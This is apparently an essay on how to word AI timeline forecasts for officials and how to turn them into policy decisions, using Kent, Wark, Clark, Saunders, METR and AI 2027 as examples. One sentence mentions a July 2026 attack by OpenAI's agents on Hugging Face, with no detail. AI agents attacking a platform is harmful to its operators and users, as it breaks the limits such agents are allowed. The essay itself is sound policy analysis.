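|---|---|---|
| Probably | 75% / 70% | 90% / 86% |
| Better than even chance | 60% / 60% | 78% / 87% |
| Could | 50% / 50% | 60% / 56% |
| Possibly | 50% / 50% | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% / 70% | 49% / 55% |

The officials mostly agreed on what "probably" meant but not on "could" or "possibly", and they disagreed about "serious possibility", as Kent's colleagues had. The 50% for "possibly" may not mean that people read it as an even chance. When people marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so someone who took the word to mean anything from 10% to 90% also counted as 50%.

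Wark found the same problem with vague dates. Of the respondents, 19% took "the next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. AI forecasts often use this phrase. An official who hears it at the end of 2026 might plan for 2029 or for 2031, so a briefing should name the year.

The survey is about sixty years old, and Wark admits that he couldn't control how people filled it in. Its great advantage is that its participants wrote and read such estimates for a living, whereas most later experiments recruited members of the public.

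David Budescu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies on the IPCC's terms. Their 2014 study covered 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries, who read IPCC statements in 17 languages and judged what probability each one conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC meant, and "very unlikely" as more likely. When the researchers put the numerical range next to the word, the answers moved closer to the IPCC's meaning and people distinguished the terms better, and the pattern held across languages.

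A briefing writer can easily copy this by writing "unlikely (about 30%)" instead of relying on a key at the back of the document. The number also helps with a problem that vexed Kent, who thought that a 30% chance of something important was highly significant but that calling it "improbable" would make readers dismiss it.

Officials seem able to handle percentages. In experiments that Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2017, national security professionals judged proposals for risky actions, with the chances given in either words or percentages. Those who saw percentages were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering further information. This counts against the fear that numbers make officials reckless. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and with AI, doing nothing may also be risky.

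Admitting uncertainty, which some briefers worry will lose them the reader's trust, reduced trust only slightly in five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. The 5,780 participants were members of the public who read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, with or without a statement that the true value might differ. They noticed the uncertainty, but most of the loss of trust in the figure and its source came from vague verbal statements, and a numerical range did little harm. The figures described the present, so the experiments don't show what happens to trust when a forecast turns out wrong.

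### The objection that numbers look too exact

Many analysts dislike putting "30%" on an event like M because it suggests a measurement that nobody has made. Kent shared some of this concern, and cut his first chart from eleven terms to five because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. A colleague accused him of giving language "a bogus precision".

In 2018, Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters' numbers are more precise than their knowledge. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad categories, including the seven that US intelligence analysts use, and compared the results with what happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, so the finer distinctions had contained real information.

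The forecasters were volunteers, not officials, and most of their questions resolved fairly soon. Nobody has comparable data on AI milestones five or ten years away, for which precise probabilities may well be less useful. The 2017 experiments also found that people who had to estimate probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they answered in numbers, particularly if they were bad at estimating. These are reasons to round long-range forecasts to the nearest five or ten points and to ask forecasters for their track records, but they don't justify going back to vague words like "could".

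Replacing a number with a word also doesn't make a forecast more modest. A US analyst who writes "unlikely" has committed to a probability of 20–45%, and a reader who doesn't know the scale will substitute their own number. An analyst who thinks 30% is too precise can write "roughly 20 to 40%", which states the uncertainty openly.

Kent conceded to his critics, whom he called "poets", that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen term. This is another reason to print the word and the number together, since each reader can use whichever they prefer.

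### Why confidence needs its own sentence

An analyst can give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to M arriving by the end of 2030. A thousand more tosses wouldn't change the estimate for the coin, but one good experiment might move the estimate for M to 30% or 70%. *Analytic confidence* means how well founded an estimate is, and it is high for the coin and low for M.

In everyday English, people mix up confidence and likelihood. "We have low confidence that M will arrive by 2028" could mean that M probably won't arrive by then, or that the analysts have little evidence either way. A reader told "We have high confidence that M is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "unlikely" and treat a 30% chance as negligible. For this reason, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

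The rule came after the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which preceded the Iraq War and a fruitless search for weapons of mass destruction. A National Intelligence University study lists that estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty and confidence, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

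The UK government and the IPCC also separate probability from confidence. The UK has a framework for each, and the IPCC bases confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. A confidence level therefore needs a reason attached. An official who reads only "low confidence" may wonder whether better data exist. If the forecaster adds "because nobody has tested a system on projects this long," the official learns of a test that somebody could commission.

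Confidence statements are also easy to misuse. Anyone can have high confidence that M is *possible*, because such a weak claim needs little evidence, but starting the sentence with "We have high confidence" makes it sound like a finding.

### Ord, Clark and Saunders

Toby Ord has suggested telling policymakers that the leading forecasters "can't rule out" transformative AI before 2030 and consider it probable before 2040. This wording gives two dates with a different strength of claim for each, so a journalist can't easily shorten it to a single predicted year, which could mislead readers. In *broad timelines*, Ord points out that "4 years" is a poor summary of Kokotajlo's forecast because almost everyone would hear it as "between 3 and 5 years". He imagines a smart policymaker summarizing the same forecast as anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, with a 1 in 5 chance of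 falling outside that range.

The weak part of Ord's wording is "can't rule out". His figures imply a 10% to 20% chance of transformative AI before 2030, since his 80% interval starts three years out and he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance within five years. Kokotajlo's figures, for a somewhat different milestone, imply between 27% and 50%. "Can't rule out" is true of both, but it badly understates Kokotajlo's view. A clumsier but much more useful wording is "Leading AI forecasters give it anywhere from about a 10% to nearly a 50% chance before 2030, and most think it will probably happen before 2040".

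In *Automating AI Research*, published in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. If 30% means by the end of 2027, he gave another 30% to 2028 alone. Someone who reaches January 2028 without such a system should then put the chance of one arriving that year at 30 ÷ 70, or about 43%.

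Clark also explained why he favored 2028 over 2027. He thinks AI research needs some creativity, which AI systems haven't yet shown in a major way. An official can watch for signs of that creativity. He wrote that a miss would mean today's methods have a fundamental deficiency. That seems too strong, because his own numbers imply a 40% chance of a miss, and the cause might only be a delay.

Clark is less consistent about his milestone than about his numbers. At the start of the essay, the milestone is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so the forecast event itself includes a possibility claim. People could argue indefinitely over whether a system *could plausibly* do this. Near the end, the milestone is a leading model able to train its successor by itself, which is much easier to check. Clark also expects a proof of concept with a smaller model within a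 year or two, which a hurried reader might mistake for the milestone.

Clark's numbers changed little when news sites reported them. Axios reported the "60%+ chance" with its date. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gave both figures, although it changed "for 2027" to "by 2027", which a strict reader could take to mean before the year begins. Hassabis gave no probability in his interview, so news sites chose their own verbs. Clark's forecast would have been less clear in words alone, because he called 60% "likely", which fits the US and UK scales but falls below the IPCC's threshold of 66%.

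Officials sometimes have to ask forecasters for a probability. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) calls it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years" but gives no probability. The Decoder dropped "plausible" from its headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, and TIME wrote that Saunders thinks AGI "may be in as little as three years".

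At the end of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Saunders replied that he had seen "at least a 10% chance" that something potentially catastrophic would exist within about three years, but that it would probably take longer. "Probably" implies that he put the chance below 50%, so the senators learned that his estimate was between 10% and 50%, which they could not have worked out from the prepared statement.

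Saunders's 10% was for something catastrophically dangerous, whereas Senator Blumenthal had asked about AI as smart as people and the written statement was about AGI. An AI system might be dangerous long before it could do most jobs, so a briefing that says "an OpenAI insider gave AGI a 10% chance by 2027" would misreport Saunders. Another witness, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, told Blumenthal that she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and she recommended talking about specific tasks.

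### Rewriting a briefing on M

Suppose five analysts in a government department have adopted the forecast for M, and that M concerns AI doing research. Their first draft reads:

> Experts warn that AI could automate research as soon as 2027. Progress is on track, and the most likely date is 2028. We have high confidence that this is a serious possibility, and the department should expect major change in the next few years.

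Nothing here contradicts the forecast, but a minister would probably conclude that M will arrive in 2028. The forecast gives that year only a 20% chance. A better version, with details invented for the example, is:

> We estimate a 10% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be able to carry out a month-long research project by itself. The chance rises to 30% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030. To count, a system must work from only a written question and produce results that outside reviewers accept in at least eight out of ten projects that would take a skilled researcher a month. It counts even if its developer has not released it. The end of 2027 is the earliest date worth planning for if the department wants to be ready for anything with at least a 10% chance. The figures allow for a 15% chance that governments or companies halt the training of leading models for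 a year or more before the end of 2028. Without such a halt, the 2028 figure would be about 35%. We have low confidence in these estimates because they extend a trend measured on shorter projects, and nobody has tested a system on month-long ones. One of our five analysts puts the 2028 figure at 10%, because current systems still depend on people to decide which ideas are worth testing. We will review the estimate in June 2027. If a system can complete two-week projects at the same success rate by then, we expect to raise the 2028 figure to about 50%. If none can complete one-week projects, we expect to lower it to about 15%.

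The cumulative probabilities come first because they are the main message, and ODNI wants the main message at the top of a report. They replace "could", "the most likely date" and "the next few years". Giving three of them also shows the minister how quickly the chance grows.

The definition replaces "automate research", which might mean assisting researchers or replacing them entirely. It specifies a success rate and who will judge whether it has been met. The sentence about unreleased systems is for security officials, who may have to act before a public release.

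The earliest date worth planning for depends partly on how much risk the department will accept, but "as soon as 2027" made it seem like a fact about AI. The new version gives the probability cutoff, so a minister who wants to prepare for anything with more than a 5% chance can ask for an earlier date without disputing the forecast.

The phrase "on track" hid the assumption that nothing would interrupt the trend. The conditions in the rewritten forecast let the minister check the arithmetic. If a long halt would cut the 2028 figure to 5%, the overall chance is (85% × 35%) + (15% × 5%), or about 30%. The conditions also show how much the forecast depends on decisions the minister's own government might make.

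In the draft, "high confidence" applied only to the claim that M is possible. The new version includes a separate sentence explaining that the analysts have low confidence in their numbers, and why.

The draft left out the dissenting analyst. A minister who hears from her later might suspect the team of hiding her view. Her 10% is a third of the main estimate, and the minister could ask about her reason for it. Both ODNI and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require analysts to deal openly with significant differences in judgment, although their examples are differences between agencies or departments.

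In the last paragraph, the team commits to revising its estimate for stated reasons, and the possible revisions have to be consistent with the current estimate. Suppose the team sees a 30% chance of the good result in June, which would raise its estimate to 50%, a 40% chance of the bad one, which would lower it to 15%, and a 30% chance of something in between, which would leave it at 30%. The average of the later estimates, weighted by probability, is (30% × 50%) + (40% × 15%) + (30% × 30%) = 30%, the same as today's estimate. If the average were 40%, the team's estimate should already be 40%.

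The team also cut the line telling the department to "expect major change". It isn't part of the forecast, and the minister can draw that conclusion from the figures.

The new version is several times as long as the draft, and somebody will shorten it. Kent's office once had to produce tables of guesses about a foreign weapons stockpile. It feared that the tables would get separated from the warnings, so it printed a caution across them in red. The analysts can likewise keep the warning attached to their forecast by writing the short version themselves: "About a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030, on thin evidence."

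## Using a forecast to decide when to act

The minister who reads the rewritten briefing learns that M has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2028. Whether those chances justify a new law or a larger budget depends on what the measure costs, how much harm it would prevent and how long it takes to work.

### The cost threshold

Suppose M would cause a loss of $30 billion, and a measure costing $3 billion would cut that loss in half. If M arrives, the measure saves 15. If M never arrives, the minister has spent 3 for nothing. On average the measure saves 15 multiplied by the probability of M, so it is worth its cost when:

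probability × 15 > 3

Dividing both sides by 15 gives a threshold of 20%. The general rule is to act if:

probability > cost of the measure ÷ loss it prevents

The divisor is the loss that the measure prevents, not the whole loss. A minister who divided 3 by 30 would get 10% and act too readily.

The threshold reflects the unequal losses from acting needlessly and failing to act. A minister who acts when M never comes loses 3, the price of the measure. One who does nothing when M does come loses 12 more than necessary, which is the 15 the measure would have saved minus its price. The second loss is four times the first, so the measure breaks even when M is four times as likely not to come as to come, which is again a 20% chance of M.

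M passes this test only if the protection lasts long enough. If the 3 covers protection until the end of 2027, the relevant probability is 10% and the measure isn't worth taking. If it covers protection until the end of 2028, the probability is 30% and the measure is worth taking.

A possibility claim is enough to justify acting only when the threshold is very low, as in the earlier example of a pause that is worthwhile at any chance above 0.1%. If a measure has a 20% threshold, policymakers can't use "M could arrive by 2028" to decide whether the threshold has been met.

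The rule also shows when officials don't need to settle a disagreement between forecasters. In a November 2026 debate, Ege Erdil put the chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both forecasts support a measure with a 5% threshold, but only Kokotajlo's supports one with a 35% threshold, so it is worth finding out who is right before deciding on the second measure. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two agreed the world needs a workable plan at either probability.

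Estimates of the loss are often less reliable than the probability. If the measure might save from 5 to 45, its threshold could be from 60% down to 7%. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still disagree, because they balance security against innovation differently. A minister who especially fears a large loss may reasonably act below the threshold, as people do when they insure their homes.

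### Allowing for lead time

In the example so far, a measure works as soon as the minister approves it. But most measures have a *lead time*, the delay between the decision and its taking effect. A testing agency has to hire staff, and a law has to pass and come into force.

Suppose the minister decides at the end of 2026 to adopt a measure that takes two years to prepare. It will be ready at the end of 2028, and there is a 30% chance that M will have arrived by then. The measure helps if M arrives later, and there is a 60% chance that M arrives between 2029 and 2050. The average saving is therefore 0.60 × 15 = 9, well above the cost of 3, so the measure is worth doing at some point.

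Whether to start now or next year is a separate question. If the minister waits a year, the measure will be ready at the end of 2029 instead. The delay matters only if M arrives during 2029, which has a 10% chance. Starting now is therefore worth 0.10 × 15 = 1.5, and the minister should compare that with what a year's delay would save.

Delaying a one-time cost of 3 saves little. At 5% interest, keeping the money for a year earns 0.15. A minister who waits also avoids paying for a measure that would come too late if M arrives during 2027, an expected saving of 0.10 × 3 = 0.3. Together these savings come to less than 0.5, so the minister should start now unless next year's evidence is likely to show that the measure isn't needed. But some measures cost more the longer they run. If a restriction on AI developers would cost 2 in the extra year, the minister should wait.

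With a one-year lead time, delaying by a year is no longer worthwhile. A measure started now is ready at the end of 2027, and one started next year is ready at the end of 2028. Starting now helps if M arrives in 2028, which has a 20% chance, so the expected benefit is 0.20 × 15 = 3, which is more than the 2 saved by delaying.

| Lead time | Ready if started now | Chance that M arrives first | Value of starting now, not in a year |
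|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | End of 2027 | 10% | 20% × 15 = 3 |
| 2 years | End of 2028 | 30% | 10% × 15 = 1.5 |
| 3 years | End of 2029 | 40% | 10% × 15 = 1.5 |
| 5 years | End of 2031 | 54% | 4% × 15 = 0.6 |

People who hear that M may be close usually conclude that they should hurry, but a short timeline also favors measures that work quickly. The one-year measure would be in time for 80% of the probability that M arrives by 2050, and the two-year measure for 60%, so the quicker one can be three-quarters as effective and still save as much on average. A voluntary testing agreement that companies could sign this year may therefore be a better choice than a stronger law that takes effect in 2029.

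### Planning for early and late arrival

Toby Ord argues that planners should prepare for the whole range of dates that experts find credible. In *broad timelines*, he warns that ministers may treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, when only blunt and hasty responses remain.

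Ord wants governments to hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, since the world is least prepared for it. He also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence, and he used to think it was too late to write another. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book would be in time in about four cases out of five.

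M's forecaster expects an earlier arrival than Ord does, and a measure with a five-year lead time has a 54% chance of coming too late for M. But M has a 36% chance of arriving between 2032 and 2050, so the measure saves 0.36 × 15 = 5.4 on average, more than its cost of 3. The calculation supports Ord's view that slow work can be worthwhile on a short timeline, though such work is less urgent because waiting a year loses only 0.6.

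Slow measures also risk being outdated by the time they take effect, as Ord describes. By 2035, US politics may have changed, different companies may lead the field, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. A measure designed around today's companies could lose much of its value. The five-year measure breaks even if it keeps 56% of its intended effect (3 ÷ 5.4), so an official should ask whether it would still work under a different government and with different developers.

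thezvi, who expects AI to advance much sooner than Ord does, reaches a similar conclusion about planning. He rejects plans that need more time than 2027 may allow, and also plans that assume the crucial events happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

Others would plan around the early end of the distribution. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, proposes using the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median, as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. A larger loss justifies acting at a lower probability, but the cutoff should depend on the cost of the measure and the loss it would prevent, so 10% has no special standing. Acting after the 10% date can also still be useful, although the word "deadline" suggests otherwise. For M, that date is the end of 2027, and a treaty that took effect a year later would still have a 70% chance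 of being in place before M.

### The case for acting within a year

On November 13, 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, who has written research notes for METR, argued for very fast measures in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026). He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks a company may reach superintelligence without having solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In a substantial share of those cases, he argues, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or "aggressive pacing" within 6 to 12 months of his writing.

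He therefore recommends persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for government, or lobbying California for a law or executive order. He would turn to Congress or the White House only after an incident about ten times as severe as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He thinks most people without technical backgrounds who work on AI safety are pursuing strategies that won't produce results in time.

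In a note added to an older post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic now puts his median for AGI at around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. He gives METR's study of Anthropic as his main reason.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered unreleased models, computing power and staff surveys. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. They estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

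METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR considers such self-reports hard to interpret.

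The result also depends on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different methods give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

If the doubling is real, it implies a much larger change in how researchers work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that research labor would have to rise roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. A model's capability depends on how much computing power its developer trains it with and how efficient the training methods are. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both research labor and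 computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it feeds on itself depends on whether AI labor grows fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more data. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet do the most important work alone. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

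Jurkovic's emphasis on speed fits the lead-time calculation. On his forecast, a law that takes two years would be ready at the end of 2028, after the median date for superintelligence, so it would probably come too late. A measure that takes effect within a year has a better chance of being in time.

The threshold rule depends on the probability of the loss, and superintelligence could arrive without causing one. Suppose an official gives it a 50% chance of arriving in the period that a pause would cover, and a 40% chance of then causing the loss of 30. The probability of the loss is then 50% × 40% = 20%, exactly at the threshold. A second official who accepts the 50% but lowers the 40% to 20% gets 10%, and should reject a pause that costs 3. The two disagree only about alignment, so more evidence of acceleration would not settle the matter between them.

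A pause would also have to reduce the expected loss. If companies resume a year later with the same unsolved problems, the pause has delayed the loss without halving it. A campaign with a 10% chance of winning a pause has only a tenth of the pause's expected benefit, but the country also bears the pause's downsides only if the campaign succeeds. A low chance of success may therefore make the campaign a poor use of money without making the pause a bad policy.

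Jurkovic's own forecasts are a reason to prefer measures that a government can reverse. By February 2026 he had moved his median for AGI back to the end of 2029, so it had shifted two years one way and then two years back. A restriction that expires after a year unless legislators renew it would do less harm than a permanent one if his forecast moves later again.

### Costly measures and remote dangers

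When Amodei called for companies to slow down, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor object to any restriction based on speculative risk estimates.

The threshold rule shows why critics worry. If a measure would prevent a loss of 15,000 instead of 15, a cost of 3 is worth paying once the probability reaches 0.02%, and a cost of 3,000 once it reaches 20%. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster is 0.02% or a tenth of that, so the decision depends on a guess. Someone can also justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough loss.

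Measures can also do harm. A pause in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. Suppose that, if M arrives, a measure has a 60% chance of preventing a loss of 15 and a 40% chance of adding a loss of 10. Its average benefit in that case is (60% × 15) − (40% × 10) = 5, and the threshold rises from 20% to 60%. The probability of M does not reach 60% until the early 2030s, so a minister who shares the critics' view of the side effects should reject the measure even on a fairly short timeline.

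The critics' argument is weaker for cheap measures and for milestones that aren't remote. Governments routinely prepare for many risks that are less likely than a 30% chance within two years. Some preparation is also useful even if M never arrives. Sarma and colleagues write that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. If a security program costs 3 but brings benefits worth 2 without M, its net cost is 1 and its threshold drops to about 7%.

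### Turning a forecast into a commitment

An official who isn't ready to act on a forecast can decide in advance what evidence would be enough. A *trigger* combines an observable indicator, a threshold and a prepared response. For example, a department could commit to inspecting AI developers' security within 30 days of an independent tester finding that an AI system completes software tasks of a stated length 80% of the time. When the result came in, the department would not have to argue about timelines again.

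Sarma and colleagues propose that officials reassess plans that assume a long timeline if AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They would base security measures on AI's capabilities and help for workers on its observed effects on jobs. They think investment in innovation should continue whatever officials believe about timelines.

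A vague indicator won't work because people can dispute whether it has been met. A reader of *broad timelines* objected that people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over from humanity", one of the thresholds Ord suggests. People could also argue about "substantially automated" unless someone specifies how to measure the share of research that is automated.

The threshold has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose the department wants inspections in place before AI can complete 167-hour software tasks, about a month's work, 80% of the time. The response takes a year, and the length of task doubles every four months. There will be three doublings in that year, so the department should act at:

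167 hours ÷ 2³ = about 21 hours

If progress speeds up and the length doubles every two months, it will grow from 21 hours to 167 in six months, and the inspections will start six months late. To start them on time at that rate, the department would have to act when the length reaches 167 ÷ 2⁶, or about 2.6 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was already past that in March 2026, when METR measured it at about 3.1 hours. A department that takes the faster rate seriously therefore needs to start now or find a quicker response.

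Measurement delays also reduce the time left to act. If a tester takes four months to measure a model and publish the result, that allows for another doubling at the original rate, so the department's threshold falls from 21 hours to about 10.

Preparation can recover some of this time. Suppose the department spends 0.5 on drafting rules and training inspectors, which cuts the lead time of its main measure from two years to one. Starting the measure now would then protect the department if M arrives in 2028, a benefit worth 0.20 × 15 = 3. That is six times the cost of the preparation, but the department gains it only if it is willing to use the measure quickly.

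It can become harder to tell whether an indicator has reached its threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" shows. According to Cotra, the company's July 2026 policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. But the company was less confident in that judgment than before, because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests.

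By early November the company had told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold at the time. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15, which is long enough for more than seven months' worth of progress at twice the old pace.

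Better measurement might have given an earlier warning. In May, METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought it revealed little about the overall level of risk. Even the November estimates do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold, since the estimated accelerations range from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

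Outsiders can't easily check because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a "road map" for going faster. That is a serious reason not to publish the details, but a company could still show them to a government in confidence. A government that wants to tie its response to this indicator will need that access, and thezvi has endorsed a suggestion that Congress obtain it by subpoena.

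## Reporting a changed forecast

A department that ties a measure to a forecast will eventually have to tell its minister that the forecast has changed. Forecasters often change a date because they have learned something, but outsiders can read the change as an admission that the old date was worthless. AI 2027 is an unusually well-documented example of a changing forecast because its authors have kept publishing their numbers.

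### The year in the title

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI's progress from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. The later medians were in the site's first footnote, where few readers would look.

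Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland explains in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

Critics asked why a team with median forecasts of 2028 and 2031 had not set its story in 2029 or 2030. They feared that if 2027 passed without AGI, the public would dismiss the warning. Lifland replied that a scenario can use the most likely year if that year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are open about the choice. He conceded that pushing for a year between his own forecast and Kokotajlo's would have been reasonable. On the podcast, he said the scenario's name had made people focus on the date more than the team anticipated, though he thinks many of them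 rightly concluded that AI could advance quickly.

A scenario written step by step also tends to finish early. Suppose a project has four stages, and each has a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of taking an extra year. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will have every stage finish on time. The chance of that is only 0.7⁴, or 24%, while the chance of exactly one delay is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or 41%. The most likely finishing date is therefore a year later than the one in the scenario. A scenario's date can differ from its writers' forecast, so a briefing that cites the scenario should give both.

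### What the newspapers compared

In December 2025 the team published a new forecasting model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which put full coding automation about 3–5 years later than their previous model had. The Guardian reported the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, The Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror also covered it.

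In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a correction describing three kinds of error in articles about its forecasts. Some articles implied that the team had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Most compared the old modal year with a date from the new model or with Kokotajlo's new median. They also treated the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although that output was based on Lifland's assumptions.

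The table shows how the forecasts for AGI had really changed.

| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

Each row shows a delay, so the newspapers had a real change to report. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. But a reader who compares the 2027 in the top row with Lifland's 2035 will conclude that one expert's forecast moved by eight years.

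The new model's website also caused confusion because it displayed the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ a lot from the median of the full forecast, which comes from running the model many times with varying inputs. The forecasters also adjusted the model's results for things it left out. In April 2025, for example, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while a version of the old model gave December 2028. So a 3–5 year shift between the models didn't mean that anyone's opinion had moved that far.

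The team accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison of mode and median wrong "but tricky", because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. It also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions, although the website had always labeled whose assumptions it was showing. The AI 2027 site had carried a note about the modal year since November 22, 2025, before the new model came out, but the note evidently did not prevent the mistake.

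The mistake was still circulating nine months later. On October 12, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Kokotajlo had actually moved it from 2028 to December 2030, and 2034 is much closer to Lifland's median. The article was also out of date, because by October both men had twice moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

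### One milestone through 2026

The later changes are easiest to follow for one milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The table leaves out April 2025 because the team was then forecasting the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone.

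AI Futures Project gave specific reasons for the April change. It switched to METR's newer time horizon data and added results for three new models. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of how long the horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

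Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At 4 months each, that brings the date forward by a little over six months. The team's full model is more complicated, but this rough calculation suggests that a substantial part of Kokotajlo's change of about a year and a half came from his judgment of one AI system, Opus 4.6. An official less impressed by Opus 4.6 could accept the new measurements and still choose a later date than he did.

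Part of the August change may come from a change in what the forecasts assume. Earlier forecasts did not specify whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters had made different assumptions. Since August, all their forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even without having learned anything new about AI.

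In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that another milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The team changed its forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They inferred from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November, which Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance.

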